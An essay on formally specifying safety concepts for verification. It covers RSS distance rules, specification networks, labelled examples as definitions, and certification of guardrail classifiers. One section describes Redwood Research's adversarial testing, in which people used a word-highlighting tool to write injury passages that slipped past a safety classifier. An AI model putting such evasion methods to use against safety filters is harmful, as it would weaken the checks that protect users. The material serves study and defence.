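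Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car using the model "will never cause an accident". But the proof applies only if the front car brakes no harder than the assumed maximum, the rear car can brake as hard as the model requires, and the car using the model has accurate positions for the others.

### RSS in standards and regulation

Intel, which owned Mobileye, hoped that RSS would lead to a common definition of safe driving. In a statement to the US Congress, Intel (2020) asked for tests that use a deterministic safety model instead of a probabilistic one, and reported that RSS would be the starting point for a new IEEE standard. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* described the plan at the time as a mathematical model that engineers could verify.

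IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, is less ambitious. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in common situations, such as a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. A developer's safety model can be an equation or a set of conceptual rules, and the standard sets no pass or fail criteria. It also relies on ordinary language, defining behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable" rate of occurrence.

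IEEE (2026) reports that a guide to applying the standard was published in April 2025 and that an amendment of May 2026 covers more situations and road users. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Intel or Mobileye. RSS had more direct success in China. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* reports that an industry alliance's 2019 standard there uses RSS to define a minimum safe distance, a dangerous situation and a proper response.

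In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain. The rules state their central requirements in words. A vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and manufacturers must give evidence that it "poses no unreasonable risk", according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. This evidence goes in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft did not prescribe a single performance threshold. An official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

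Researchers still use RSS and similar formulas to define such words precisely in tests. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a formula for the "competent and careful driver" from an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, with RSS as an additional check. The formula can show that such a driver could have avoided a collision that the automated car did not, but only in conflicts along the direction of travel.

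### A railway sign with a written definition

Measurable quantities can sometimes define a visual concept too. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) studied three German signs for shunting, the moving of trains around a yard. One means "stop" and the other two allow a train to pass. Each shows two semicircles, and the signs differ only in the angle of the semicircles, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

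Roßbach and Leuschel could therefore write a definition under which an image shows the stop sign if it contains two outlines that don't overlap, have similar areas and angles, fall within a certain size range, and lie within 18 degrees of horizontal. For the other two signs, only the expected angle changes. A neural network finds a sign in the camera image and proposes a label. A short program then checks the cropped image against the definition and rejects the label if the image doesn't fit.

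They tested three versions of the network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs. The check reduced the networks' false detections from between 3,545 and 5,944 to between 0 and 3. It also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct detections, so the networks found only about half of the signs. One image met every condition without showing the right sign. Stricter limits on the angle would have excluded it, but also more real signs.

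The check does not catch signs that the network overlooks, and Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other safeguards for those. They made the test images by pasting altered copies of a few signs onto railway scenes, so the results may not carry over to a real yard, and they had not yet verified the checking program. Still, the study shows that at least one visual concept has a usable definition in terms of pixels. The definition worked because people designed the signs to be simple and to differ in one respect, which is not true of pedestrians. It also depends on the network to supply a cropped image that probably shows a sign, since two similar blobs elsewhere in the yard might satisfy the conditions.

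### The distance rule still needs perception

A weakness of distance rules is that they depend on something to report which objects exist and where they are. Seshia and colleagues accept that the car needs sensors to check the rule. *Hermes Seal* (2026) describes a method that lets a car prove cryptographically that it is keeping a safe distance from a stop sign without revealing its exact speed or location. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the required distance is 25.6 m. But the calculation applies only to signs the car has already detected. If the detector misses the sign, there is no distance to check, and the car can drive past without violating the formula.

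Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can validate sensing separately. They can test it on recorded data for which the correct answers are known and give the car at least two independent systems for detecting any object. If each of two systems misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, so no test has to be a billion hours long. This is a good argument for redundancy, but the failures may not be independent, because heavy snow or an unusual object could defeat both systems at once. People also have to mark the correct answers in the recorded data, so the method still depends on human judgement about what counts as an object.

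Another reply is that "any object" is an easier concept than "pedestrian". A laser scanner can measure the distance to a solid surface without recognising it. This helps with walls and parked lorries, but less with things that move, because the safe distance depends on what they might do next. IEEE 2846 has separate bounds for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, so the car must tell them apart. Even for pedestrians the bound is hard to choose, because a car that expected everyone on the pavement to run at the highest observed speed would barely move. A literature review for the standard found average crossing speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across the road.

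Perception is therefore still necessary, but the distance rule requires less of it. Engineers can check a detector's position estimates with a tape measure, but they cannot check its classification of something as harmful this way.

### Which dangers have a measurable proxy

A measurable proxy is useful if an instrument or a computer can read it and if the danger rises and falls with it in most situations. Some dangers have proxies that meet both conditions.

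| Danger | What engineers can limit | Where the limit fails |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm crushes a worker | Contact force | A robot holding a knife needs little force |
| A vehicle hits somebody | Speed and distance | The sensors miss the person |
| A pump gives a patient too much medicine | Dose per hour | The patient has an allergy |
| A software agent deletes or leaks files | Access rights | The agent misuses a right that it needs |
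| A chatbot gives harmful advice | No known quantity | |
| A chatbot manipulates its user | No known quantity | |

Access rights are exact, even though they aren't physical, because people designed them, as they did the railway signs. A computer either lets a program write to a folder or doesn't, so a verifier can use access rights in its checks.

Harmful advice has no equivalent of a safe physical distance. The number of characters by which two messages differ is measurable, but it doesn't track danger. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds one character and may kill the reader, while two recipes for the same poison may share hardly a sentence. Counting forbidden words has a similar problem, since a safety leaflet and instructions for an attack can use the same vocabulary.

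Engineers can describe a collision with positions and speeds, but a chatbot's whole system includes its readers, so a specification of danger would again need a model of what they do. Engineers can still limit what a chatbot can access and prove, for instance, that it never sends an email without permission. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot writes to the user. To judge the text, a developer needs something that responds to its meaning, usually another trained network.

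## The view that a trained network can stand in for the definition

Engineers can train a network to recognise stop signs well, even though nobody can write down which pixels make a stop sign. Xie and colleagues propose putting such a network, which they call a specification network, inside the formal specification where the definition would otherwise go. In the proof, "stop sign" then means exactly whatever the specification network recognises as one. Verifiers can use this definition because they can already handle networks.

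For a concept like "stop sign", a proof with a specification network offers more than the alternatives. It covers every image that the network recognises as a stop sign, including images nobody has taken. A road test covers only the images that the camera recorded, and robustness proofs do not use the concept.

### Turning the requirement into a query

Suppose a network f receives pictures from a car's front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. It has to decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears. Xie and colleagues train a second network, g, which receives the same picture and outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The requirement becomes

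$$\forall x:\quad g(x)=\text{yes}\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=\text{decelerate}.$$

As in a robustness proof, the verifier turns the networks' arithmetic into a formula and searches for a violation. Every neuron v gets a variable X for its output. In the most common type, the neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero if it is not:

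$$Y_v=\sum_u w_{uv}X_u,\qquad X_v=\max\{0,Y_v\}.$$

Let F(x, y) stand for all of these equations for the network f taken together, so that F(x, y) is true exactly when f turns the image x into the output y. Let G do the same for g. The verifier gives both networks the same image and adds the opposite of what the engineers want:

$$F(x,y_1)\ \wedge\ G(x,y_2)\ \wedge\ y_2=\text{yes}\ \wedge\ y_1\neq\text{decelerate}.$$

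A solution would contain an image that g recognises as a stop sign and for which f doesn't brake.

A toy version shows how a single search can cover infinitely many images. Suppose an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1 that measures redness, g outputs "yes" if x is above 0.6, and f decelerates if x is above 0.5. A violation would be an x above 0.6 but not above 0.5. No such number exists, so the requirement holds for every x. If retraining moves f's threshold to 0.7, the solver finds a violation such as x = 0.65.

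Xie and colleagues built a prototype by extending Marabou, an existing verifier. They let its queries refer to several networks, added bookkeeping to track which variable belongs to which network, and changed how it reports counterexamples. Marabou's solving procedure needed no substantial change, because it makes no difference to the logic which of the networks is the specification. (Cordeiro and colleagues list the specification language as having no implementation, but Xie and colleagues published the prototype's code.)

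Other verifiers used a common query format, VNN-LIB, that could refer to only one network at a time, so users had to merge f and g into a single file first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is not the one that runs in the car. Their new version of the format allows several networks in one query. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), every benchmark in the regular track used the new format, and the competing tools could handle most of them. A requirement with a specification network is therefore becoming an ordinary input for these tools.

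### Experiments with digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of property on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. They used ten types of sign, and shrank the sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the task manageable. The networks were very small.

| Property | What g is | Hidden neurons in f and g (digits; signs) | Digits | Signs |
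|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f outputs c | A detector for one class | 30 and 30; 36 and 15 | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved |
| If the image is realistic and f outputs c, f is confident | A network that copies its input | 10 and 10; 10 and 10 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same output | A second classifier | 60 and 60; 105 and 105 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

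Different thresholds and five sets of trained networks brought the number of verification tasks to 2,200. Each had a limit of 30 minutes on a 1.8 GHz processor with 8 GB of memory, and only one ran out of time. The many counterexamples are unsurprising, since Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to satisfy the properties.

The proofs for traffic signs are more surprising because the formula covers every possible setting of 256 pixel values. Most of these settings look like noise, and one would expect two separately trained networks to disagree on some of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the result. Alternatively, g may seldom output "yes", and a detector that never recognises its sign satisfies the property automatically. Measuring how many real signs each detector recognises would distinguish the two explanations.

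In the second property, the specification network stands in for a definition of a realistic image, which is also missing. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. One trained on photographs of digits reconstructs digits well and unfamiliar images badly, so a small reconstruction error suggests that the classifier might encounter such an image in use. When Xie and colleagues removed the condition that this error be small, the verifier returned counterexamples that often looked like random noise, and none resembled a digit from the collection. With the condition, the counterexamples looked like digits, which makes them much more useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

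In words, this second property is that the network classifies realistic images "correctly with high confidence", but the formula only requires confidence. A network that confidently mistakes every 7 for a 1 would satisfy it. So a specification network doesn't remove the need for validation, because people can still misstate the formula around it.

### What makes a good specification network

Xie and colleagues say it is crucial to train g on different data from f, to avoid systematic errors. Suppose both networks learned from photographs taken in summer, and neither can recognise a sign half covered in snow. For an image of such a sign, g outputs "no", so the formula requires nothing of f. The verifier then returns a proof even though the car would drive past the sign. If g has been trained on snowy signs, the verifier finds the same image as a counterexample.

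They would also prefer g to have a different architecture and different training settings. They don't give a separate reason, but presumably it is the same, since two networks with the same design may well make the same mistakes.

Developers could train the specification network themselves or take one from a public repository, and Xie and colleagues put theirs online to start such a collection. They also suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks, which would guarantee a minimum standard for safety-critical products. Using an outside supplier would also prevent a manufacturer from choosing a lenient g that its own f passes easily.

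A larger g would probably recognise stop signs more reliably, and it could be slow because it never has to run in a moving car. But the verifier has to analyse every neuron in both networks, so a smaller g would be easier to verify.

### Borrowing the concept from another network's internals

One way to keep the stand-in small is to attach it to the network under test. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* describes how researchers did this in 2019 with an Audi network that reads camera images and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

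People marked training images in which the road bends to the right. The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognise those images from the values of neurons near the end of Audi's network instead of from the pixels. The verifier could therefore ignore the millions of earlier neurons and search only for neuron values that the classifier recognises as "bends right" and that the remaining layers turn into "far left".

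A search over all conceivable neuron values would include many that no real image produces, so the researchers limited it to the ranges that occurred in the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. The proof holds only within those ranges, so a monitor in the car has to check the neuron values and raise a warning if any fall outside them.

Under these conditions they proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some concepts the method failed earlier, when they trained the classifier. The one for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They think the network's last layers had already discarded this information because the steering output didn't depend on it.

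The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every image, not just the training images. The researchers state this assumption explicitly and work out what guarantee remains if it fails. Let γ be the share of all images that show a right-hand bend but that the classifier misses. The proof does not cover those images, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on all the training images. If 20% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one in twenty of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee holds with probability 99%.

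This design also lacks the independence that Xie and colleagues ask for. If Audi's network confuses a wet bend with a straight road, the neuron values in its later layers may be the same for both, in which case no classifier attached there can tell them apart.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that the lists for an image and a caption that fits it are close together. An engineer can use a word such as "wheels" in a specification without labeling any images, because CLIP can already turn the word into a list to compare with an image's. One requirement might be that the classifier outputs "truck" only if the image is closer to "wheels" than to "ears".

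Putting all of CLIP into the query would make it too large to verify, so Mangal and colleagues fit a simple linear map from the classifier's internal representation of an image to CLIP's and verify the property there. They define meeting a specification relative to a particular way of scoring concepts and a particular set of inputs, which makes the source of the concepts explicit. The proof relies on CLIP's representation of "wheels" matching what people mean by the word, and on the linear map being accurate. They check the first assumption statistically.

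### Simulators and mixed specifications

The stand-in doesn't have to be a trained network. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, use the simulators that car companies already run to produce artificial training images. A simulator g takes a list of settings s, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians, and draws the corresponding image. If f is the network under test, the property to prove is

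$$\forall s:\quad \Phi(s,\,f(g(s))).$$

Here Φ can refer to pedestrians directly, because their positions are in s. The proof covers every image the simulator could produce, whereas ordinary simulator tests cover only the images somebody generates. But the method defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws as one, and engineers must express at least part of the simulator as a formula. Girard-Satabin and colleagues demonstrated the method on a toy version of a car's vision system.

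A proof about a network also has to connect to the rest of the car. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present a specification language for this in *Vehicle*. Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, with a crosswind and a sensor that can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. A small network adjusts the steering based on the last two sensor readings. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time.

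They prove in Agda, a proof assistant, that the car stays on the road as long as the network obeys one rule: if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must be between −1.25 and 1.25. Marabou then proves that the network obeys the rule. But the network doesn't work in metres. Its inputs are rescaled readings between 0 and 1, so the rule turns into conditions such as

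$$16x_0-8x_1+y_0\le 2.75,$$

which nobody could check by eye. Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. In their language an engineer writes the rule once, in metres, and a compiler produces the queries for Marabou, the statement for Agda and a training objective for the network.

The proof covers the whole simplified car, not just its network. It assumes that the model of wind and sensor is right, that Marabou's answer is correct, and that a network running with rounded numbers behaves like one with exact arithmetic. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method does not easily apply to vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. A specification network could supply such a criterion, and the specification language allows several networks in one specification, but the car example does not need one because its concepts are already distances.

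### Finding the beak

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let the user state the requirement in plain English, for example that a network classifies a bird correctly even if its beak is occluded. Beaks are in different places in different photographs, so no fixed set of pixels will do. Their procedure works on one photograph at a time:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the change ("occlude") from the sentence.
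2. A vision model that can look for any phrase draws a box around the beak.
3. The user approves the box or rejects it, in which case the result is "unknown".
4. A program writes a standard robustness query: for every image x′ that differs from the photograph x only by a mask over the box, the network must give x′ the same label as x.
5. An existing verifier answers the query.

In tests on photographs from a collection of 200 bird species and on a set of credit applications, the language models identified the object or the change correctly in 85 to 100% of cases. Finding the object in the photograph was harder. The best single setting of the vision model found it in 55% of cases, and at least one setting found it in 83%. The 83% figure is only useful if somebody can pick out the successful setting, so the user's approval matters a great deal.

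That approval makes this method different from a specification network. The vision model proposes a box, but the query contains only the coordinates, so the model's mistakes can affect the proof only if the user overlooks them. In effect, a person validates the definition of "beak" for each photograph. The drawback is that each proof covers only one photograph and its masked versions.

The translation also drops the user's requirement that the classification be correct. The query, like any robustness property, only requires the classification to stay the same, and the bird classifier in the experiment was wrong about a quarter of the time.

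### How much the view claims

Researchers who use trained stand-ins claim that they can state and check properties that verifiers could not previously express, and that the counterexamples are more useful. They rely on the stand-in being good enough, and don't claim to have defined a stop sign. Xie and colleagues also don't claim that their prototype scales to huge networks, and say that this was not the aim of their experiments.

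The idea also has support outside neural network verification. The 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", a programme for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, allows specifications to include neural predicates, which are conditions that a trained network evaluates.

Extending the idea to harm looks easy on paper. Companies already train guardrail classifiers, models that judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful so that a system can block it. If f is the chatbot and g is such a classifier, the requirement is

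$$\forall p:\quad g(f(p))=\text{harmless}.$$

Proving this for a chatbot would be much harder, since the largest network in the experiments with digits and signs had 105 hidden neurons and a chatbot has billions of parameters. But a developer can get the same guarantee without a proof by running g on every answer and replacing any that it marks as harmful with a fixed refusal that g accepts. The car's engineers could similarly run g while the car is driving and have the car brake whenever g outputs "yes", if g is fast enough. The main difficulty for a chatbot is therefore obtaining a g that recognises harm, which g has to learn from examples that people have labelled.

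## The view that labelled examples are the definition

A specification network learns its concept from labelled examples, so one could drop the network and use the examples as the definition. "Harmful" would then mean whatever people have marked as harmful, and anyone unsure of the word's meaning could read the list. The specification would contain part of the concept's extension instead of its intension.

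The main argument for this view is that people judge cases more easily than they state rules. The dictionary definition of a pedestrian leaves out somebody in a wheelchair, and engineers can see the mistake because they already know that a car must stop for that person. When a rule conflicts with a clear case, people usually change the rule. This suggests that their judgements about cases are closer to what they mean than any rule they have written down.

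A labelled set is also exact. If people have given the items x₁ to xₘ the labels y₁ to yₘ, the requirement for a system f is

$$\text{for all } i\le m:\quad f(x_i)=y_i .$$

A computer can check whether a function f matches the labels by running it on each item, and the result is conclusive for those items. Anyone can look at an item and dispute its label, which nobody can do with a single weight in a specification network.

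Hazard benchmarks for chatbots apply this idea to harm. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons published in 2025, has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, defamation and privacy, and combines written guidelines with a large collection of test prompts. The prompts supply only the questions, and chatbots write new answers that no labelled set contains, so AILuminate needs trained models to judge them.

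### Measuring what people tolerate

Labels can also determine which cases a concept covers. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect a vision system's decision either. To measure how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 participants images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one showed a car.

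Some images were unaltered, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or a different brightness. For each change, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image. The researchers placed each altered image on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) towards 1 (severe loss) and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. A vision system therefore has to recognise cars as accurately in images with frost up to 0.84 as it does in the originals. It also has to give consistent answers, whether or not they are correct, in images with frost up to 0.91.

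These requirements are exact enough for a computer to test, and they don't depend on a definition of a car. Hu and colleagues tested 13 existing image classifiers on random samples, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, including the widely used ResNet-50, which classified 99.5% of the original images correctly and 99.1% of those with random noise.

The limits apply only to the task and the kind of images tested. On a collection of small, blurry pictures, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61, so a manufacturer that changed its cameras might have to repeat the experiment. The method also needs a scale for the size of a change. For images, Hu and colleagues could use existing measures of perceived quality, but nobody has a comparable measure for messages.

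### What a finite set leaves open

Suppose there are N possible messages, and people have labelled m of them. Each of the others could be harmful or harmless, so the number of extensions that fit the labels is

$$2^{\,N-m}.$$

Suppose there are ten possible messages and six have been labelled harmful or harmless. The other four can be labelled in 16 ways. Each of the four is harmful in eight of these and harmless in the other eight, so the existing labels alone give no reason to prefer either answer. Each new label halves the number of ways to label the rest, but there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces.

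A set of labelled examples needs something that extends it to new cases. If only the listed messages were harmful, the concept would be precise but useless, because a listed recipe for poison would no longer count as harmful if somebody changed a comma.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems generalise from examples, shows how much a set can achieve if one limits the rules it has to choose between. Suppose the true rule is one of H candidates, and the examples are a random sample from the same source as all future cases. A rule that is wrong about more than a share ε of cases gets a single random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. The chance that it gets all m examples right is therefore less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most He^(−εm). To keep this below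 δ, one needs

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with confidence 0.95, and with 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, this comes to 100 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 7,231 examples. A few people could label that many messages in a week and eliminate nearly all of the roughly 10³⁰ rules. Doubling the number of candidates would require only about 69 more examples.

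Both assumptions are doubtful for harm. Future cases may not come from the same source as the examples, because people who want harmful answers from a chatbot look for requests that its developers didn't think of, and a sample of ordinary conversations contains few of those. A low error rate may also not be enough, because it is an average over all cases from the source. If 2% of messages are harmful, a rule with a 1% error rate could miss half of them, and an attacker needs to find only one.

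The second assumption is that one of the candidates is the true rule. If the candidates are rules that look only at the text, the true rule may not be among them, because harm also depends on the reader. People also don't always agree on the labels, so there may not be a single true rule. If no candidate is exactly right, the calculation changes, and it takes about 365,000 examples to measure every candidate's error to within 0.01. Choosing the candidate with the fewest mistakes then guarantees only that its error is at most 0.02 higher than that of the best candidate, which may itself be poor.

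### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, tested how well a model could learn the concept of injury, which is much simpler than harm, from labelled examples. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which nobody was newly injured (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). A second model, the classifier, had to recognise and block continuations that contained a new injury. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

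Their classifier learned only from labels, but the labellers still needed a written rule in ordinary language. A sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, it was surprisingly hard to get everyone to agree on what counted, and the guidance on edge cases grew to eight pages. Injuries to vampires, elves and dragons counted, but injuries to skeletons and zombies did not, and it was acceptable to injure an AI.

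More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them did over 95% of the work. The first training set had 166,210 snippets. Injuries are rare even in fan fiction, so the researchers used handmade rules to find likely ones, such as searching for "sliced" near a word like "sword" and away from words like "bread". To be very cautious, they set the final classifier to block any sentence with an injury score above 0.18%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

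The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 new snippets from the same source. This miss rate, below 0.1%, was about as low as could be hoped from the sample-size calculation. Ziegler and colleagues then paid people to write passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss, and gave them a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

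| | First classifier | After training on earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on almost 19,000 snippets from earlier attacks doubled the time an attacker needed to fool the classifier, but somebody with the tool could still do it in under half an hour. The ordinary test could not show this improvement or how much weakness remained, because its snippets didn't come from people trying to fool the classifier.

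In some of the misses, the reader has to infer the injury. In one, a crate will crush a character's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and the next sentence mentions only that the timer ran out. In others the injury is explicit. Astral Codex Ten describes a gentle garden scene in which a man's eyes suddenly explode and he dies, followed by a line of nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The paid attackers mostly produced borderline cases, on which the labellers disagreed more often. The researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves.

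In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler said the project needed so many people because, although a computer can easily generate attacks, a person has to check that the altered text still describes an injury. If another model could do this reliably, he said, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

The snippets also came from a narrower source than intended. The researchers had trained the story generator on the first part of an alphabetically ordered archive, and much of that part was stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The interviewer on AXRP pointed out that spy stories contain a particular type of violence, and asked how the classifier would treat somebody turning into a mushroom in *Alice in Wonderland*. Ziegler accepted that the test may have covered only certain kinds of injury. The labelled set had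 unintentionally defined "injury" mainly by the kinds found in spy stories.

The classifier was small even for 2022, with 304 million parameters, and a current model would probably flag exploding eyes. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but thought researchers would still be in much the same position, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people do.

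### Drawing a region around each example

A classifier extends a labelled set to new cases in a way that is hard to inspect. An explicit rule, such as "any image close enough to a labelled 7 is also a 7", can also extend it. Researchers rely on this rule when they treat robustness proofs as a specification of correct behaviour. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification" and object that the resulting specification is overfitted, meaning it fits the examples and little else.

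In a test on the standard collection of handwritten digits, the regions around the training images that a verifier could prove correct contained none of the test images. A new handwritten 1 often differs more from its nearest training image than an adversarial example (an image altered slightly to fool the network) does. A region large enough to include the new image would therefore also include images that the network gets wrong, and the proof would fail. So a network could satisfy the whole specification without the proofs covering any digit it is given in use.

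Geng and colleagues suggest defining the region by the network's own neurons instead. For the digit 0, they record which neurons are active for at least 99% of the training images of 0 and which are inactive for at least 99%. Any image that produces this pattern belongs to the region. The pattern fits 775 of the 980 test images of 0 and one image of another digit. If a neuron must behave the same way for every training image of 0, fewer neurons qualify, so more images fit the pattern. It then covers 967 of the test images of 0 but also 20 images of other digits. With such patterns, they could prove properties that cover up to 84% of the test images.

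This is a large improvement, but the pattern, like the classifier attached to Audi's network, reproduces the mistakes of the network under test. If a verifier proves that every image with the "0" pattern gets the label 0, and an image of a 6 has that pattern, the network is certain to mislabel the 6. Geng and colleagues show an image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1, and present it as evidence that the data can be imperfect too.

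### Ten thousand toxic prompts as a definition of harm

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues apply the idea of a region to harm in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026). They trained three guardrail classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on a public safety dataset and wanted to prove that each one blocks all harmful prompts. They used 10,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, as their definition of harmful behaviour.

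Each classifier turns a prompt into a list of numbers x, its activations, and the last layer computes a score between 0 and 1 from them:

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The classifier treats a prompt as harmful if its score is above a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts through the classifier, rotated the coordinates of the resulting points so that a box would fit them more tightly, and drew the box from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate. Every point in the box counts as harmful, including points that none of the 10,000 prompts maps to.

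It is then easy to check the whole box. The function σ always rises with its input, so the lowest score is at the corner where each coordinate takes whichever of its limits, lᵢ or uᵢ, contributes less to the sum:

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b .$$

If σ(z_min), the final score at the corner with the lowest raw score, is above τ, the classifier blocks everything in the box. Otherwise that corner is a counterexample. Suppose the classifier has two input coordinates with weights 2 and −1 and a bias b of 0, and the harmful prompts are at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a raw score of 2 and a final score of 0.88. But the smallest unrotated box around them has a corner at (1, 4), where the raw score is −2 and the final score is 0.12.

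Every box that Kezins and colleagues checked contained a counterexample, for all three classifiers and both thresholds they tried, even when they split the prompts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each. They conclude that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee.

A counterexample of this kind could lie in a corner of the box that no message reaches. Kezins and colleagues reply that some of the 10,000 prompts score far below the thresholds, as low as 0.002 for GPT-2, so the classifiers do miss harmful text. That is convincing evidence of a gap, but it also makes the proof for the single box unnecessary. Any prompt that helped to define the box and scores below the threshold is itself a counterexample inside the box, and running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts is enough to find it.

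Their second construction replaces the box with a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions fitted to the points. The classifier's raw score within each Gaussian also follows a bell curve, with some mean μ and spread s. If each Gaussian c has weight π and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of the mixture that scores above the threshold is

$$\sum_c \pi_c\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\mu_c}{s_c}\right)\right].$$

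They calculate this share at two thresholds. One best balances misses against false alarms, and the other is a cautious threshold, low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in a small test set. The false alarm figures below are calculated from the accuracy they report on 100 harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Lowest score among the 10,000 prompts | Balanced threshold | Share covered | Cautious threshold | Share covered | False alarms per 100 harmless prompts |
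|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 90% | 0.15 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 0.070 | 0.48 | 55% | 0.13 | 100% | 59 |

BERT's coverage is 100%, but at the cautious threshold of 0.13 it blocks more than half of the harmless prompts. The 100% also describes the fitted distribution, not the prompts themselves, because at least one of the 10,000 prompts scores 0.070, below the threshold. Llama caught all 100 harmful test prompts, yet its certified share is 80%. Part of the difference may arise because Kezins and colleagues had to use simplified Gaussians for such a large model, and these ignore correlations between coordinates.

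Kezins and colleagues also tested whether the regions recognise new examples of harm. They built each box from 9,900 of the prompts and counted how many of the other 100 fell inside. For Llama, 23% fell inside, and clustering raised this to 28% at most. Simplified Gaussians captured up to 97%. The researchers attribute the low figure for the box to Llama's representations of harm being spread over a very wide area.

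Some new examples may be excluded only because the definition uses a box, which requires every coordinate to be within the range of the earlier examples. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates. In any one of them, a new prompt from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. But if the coordinates varied independently, only 44% of new prompts would stay within the range in all 4,096. So a definition made from almost 10,000 examples can exclude most new examples of the same kind, even if they are not unusual in any meaningful way.

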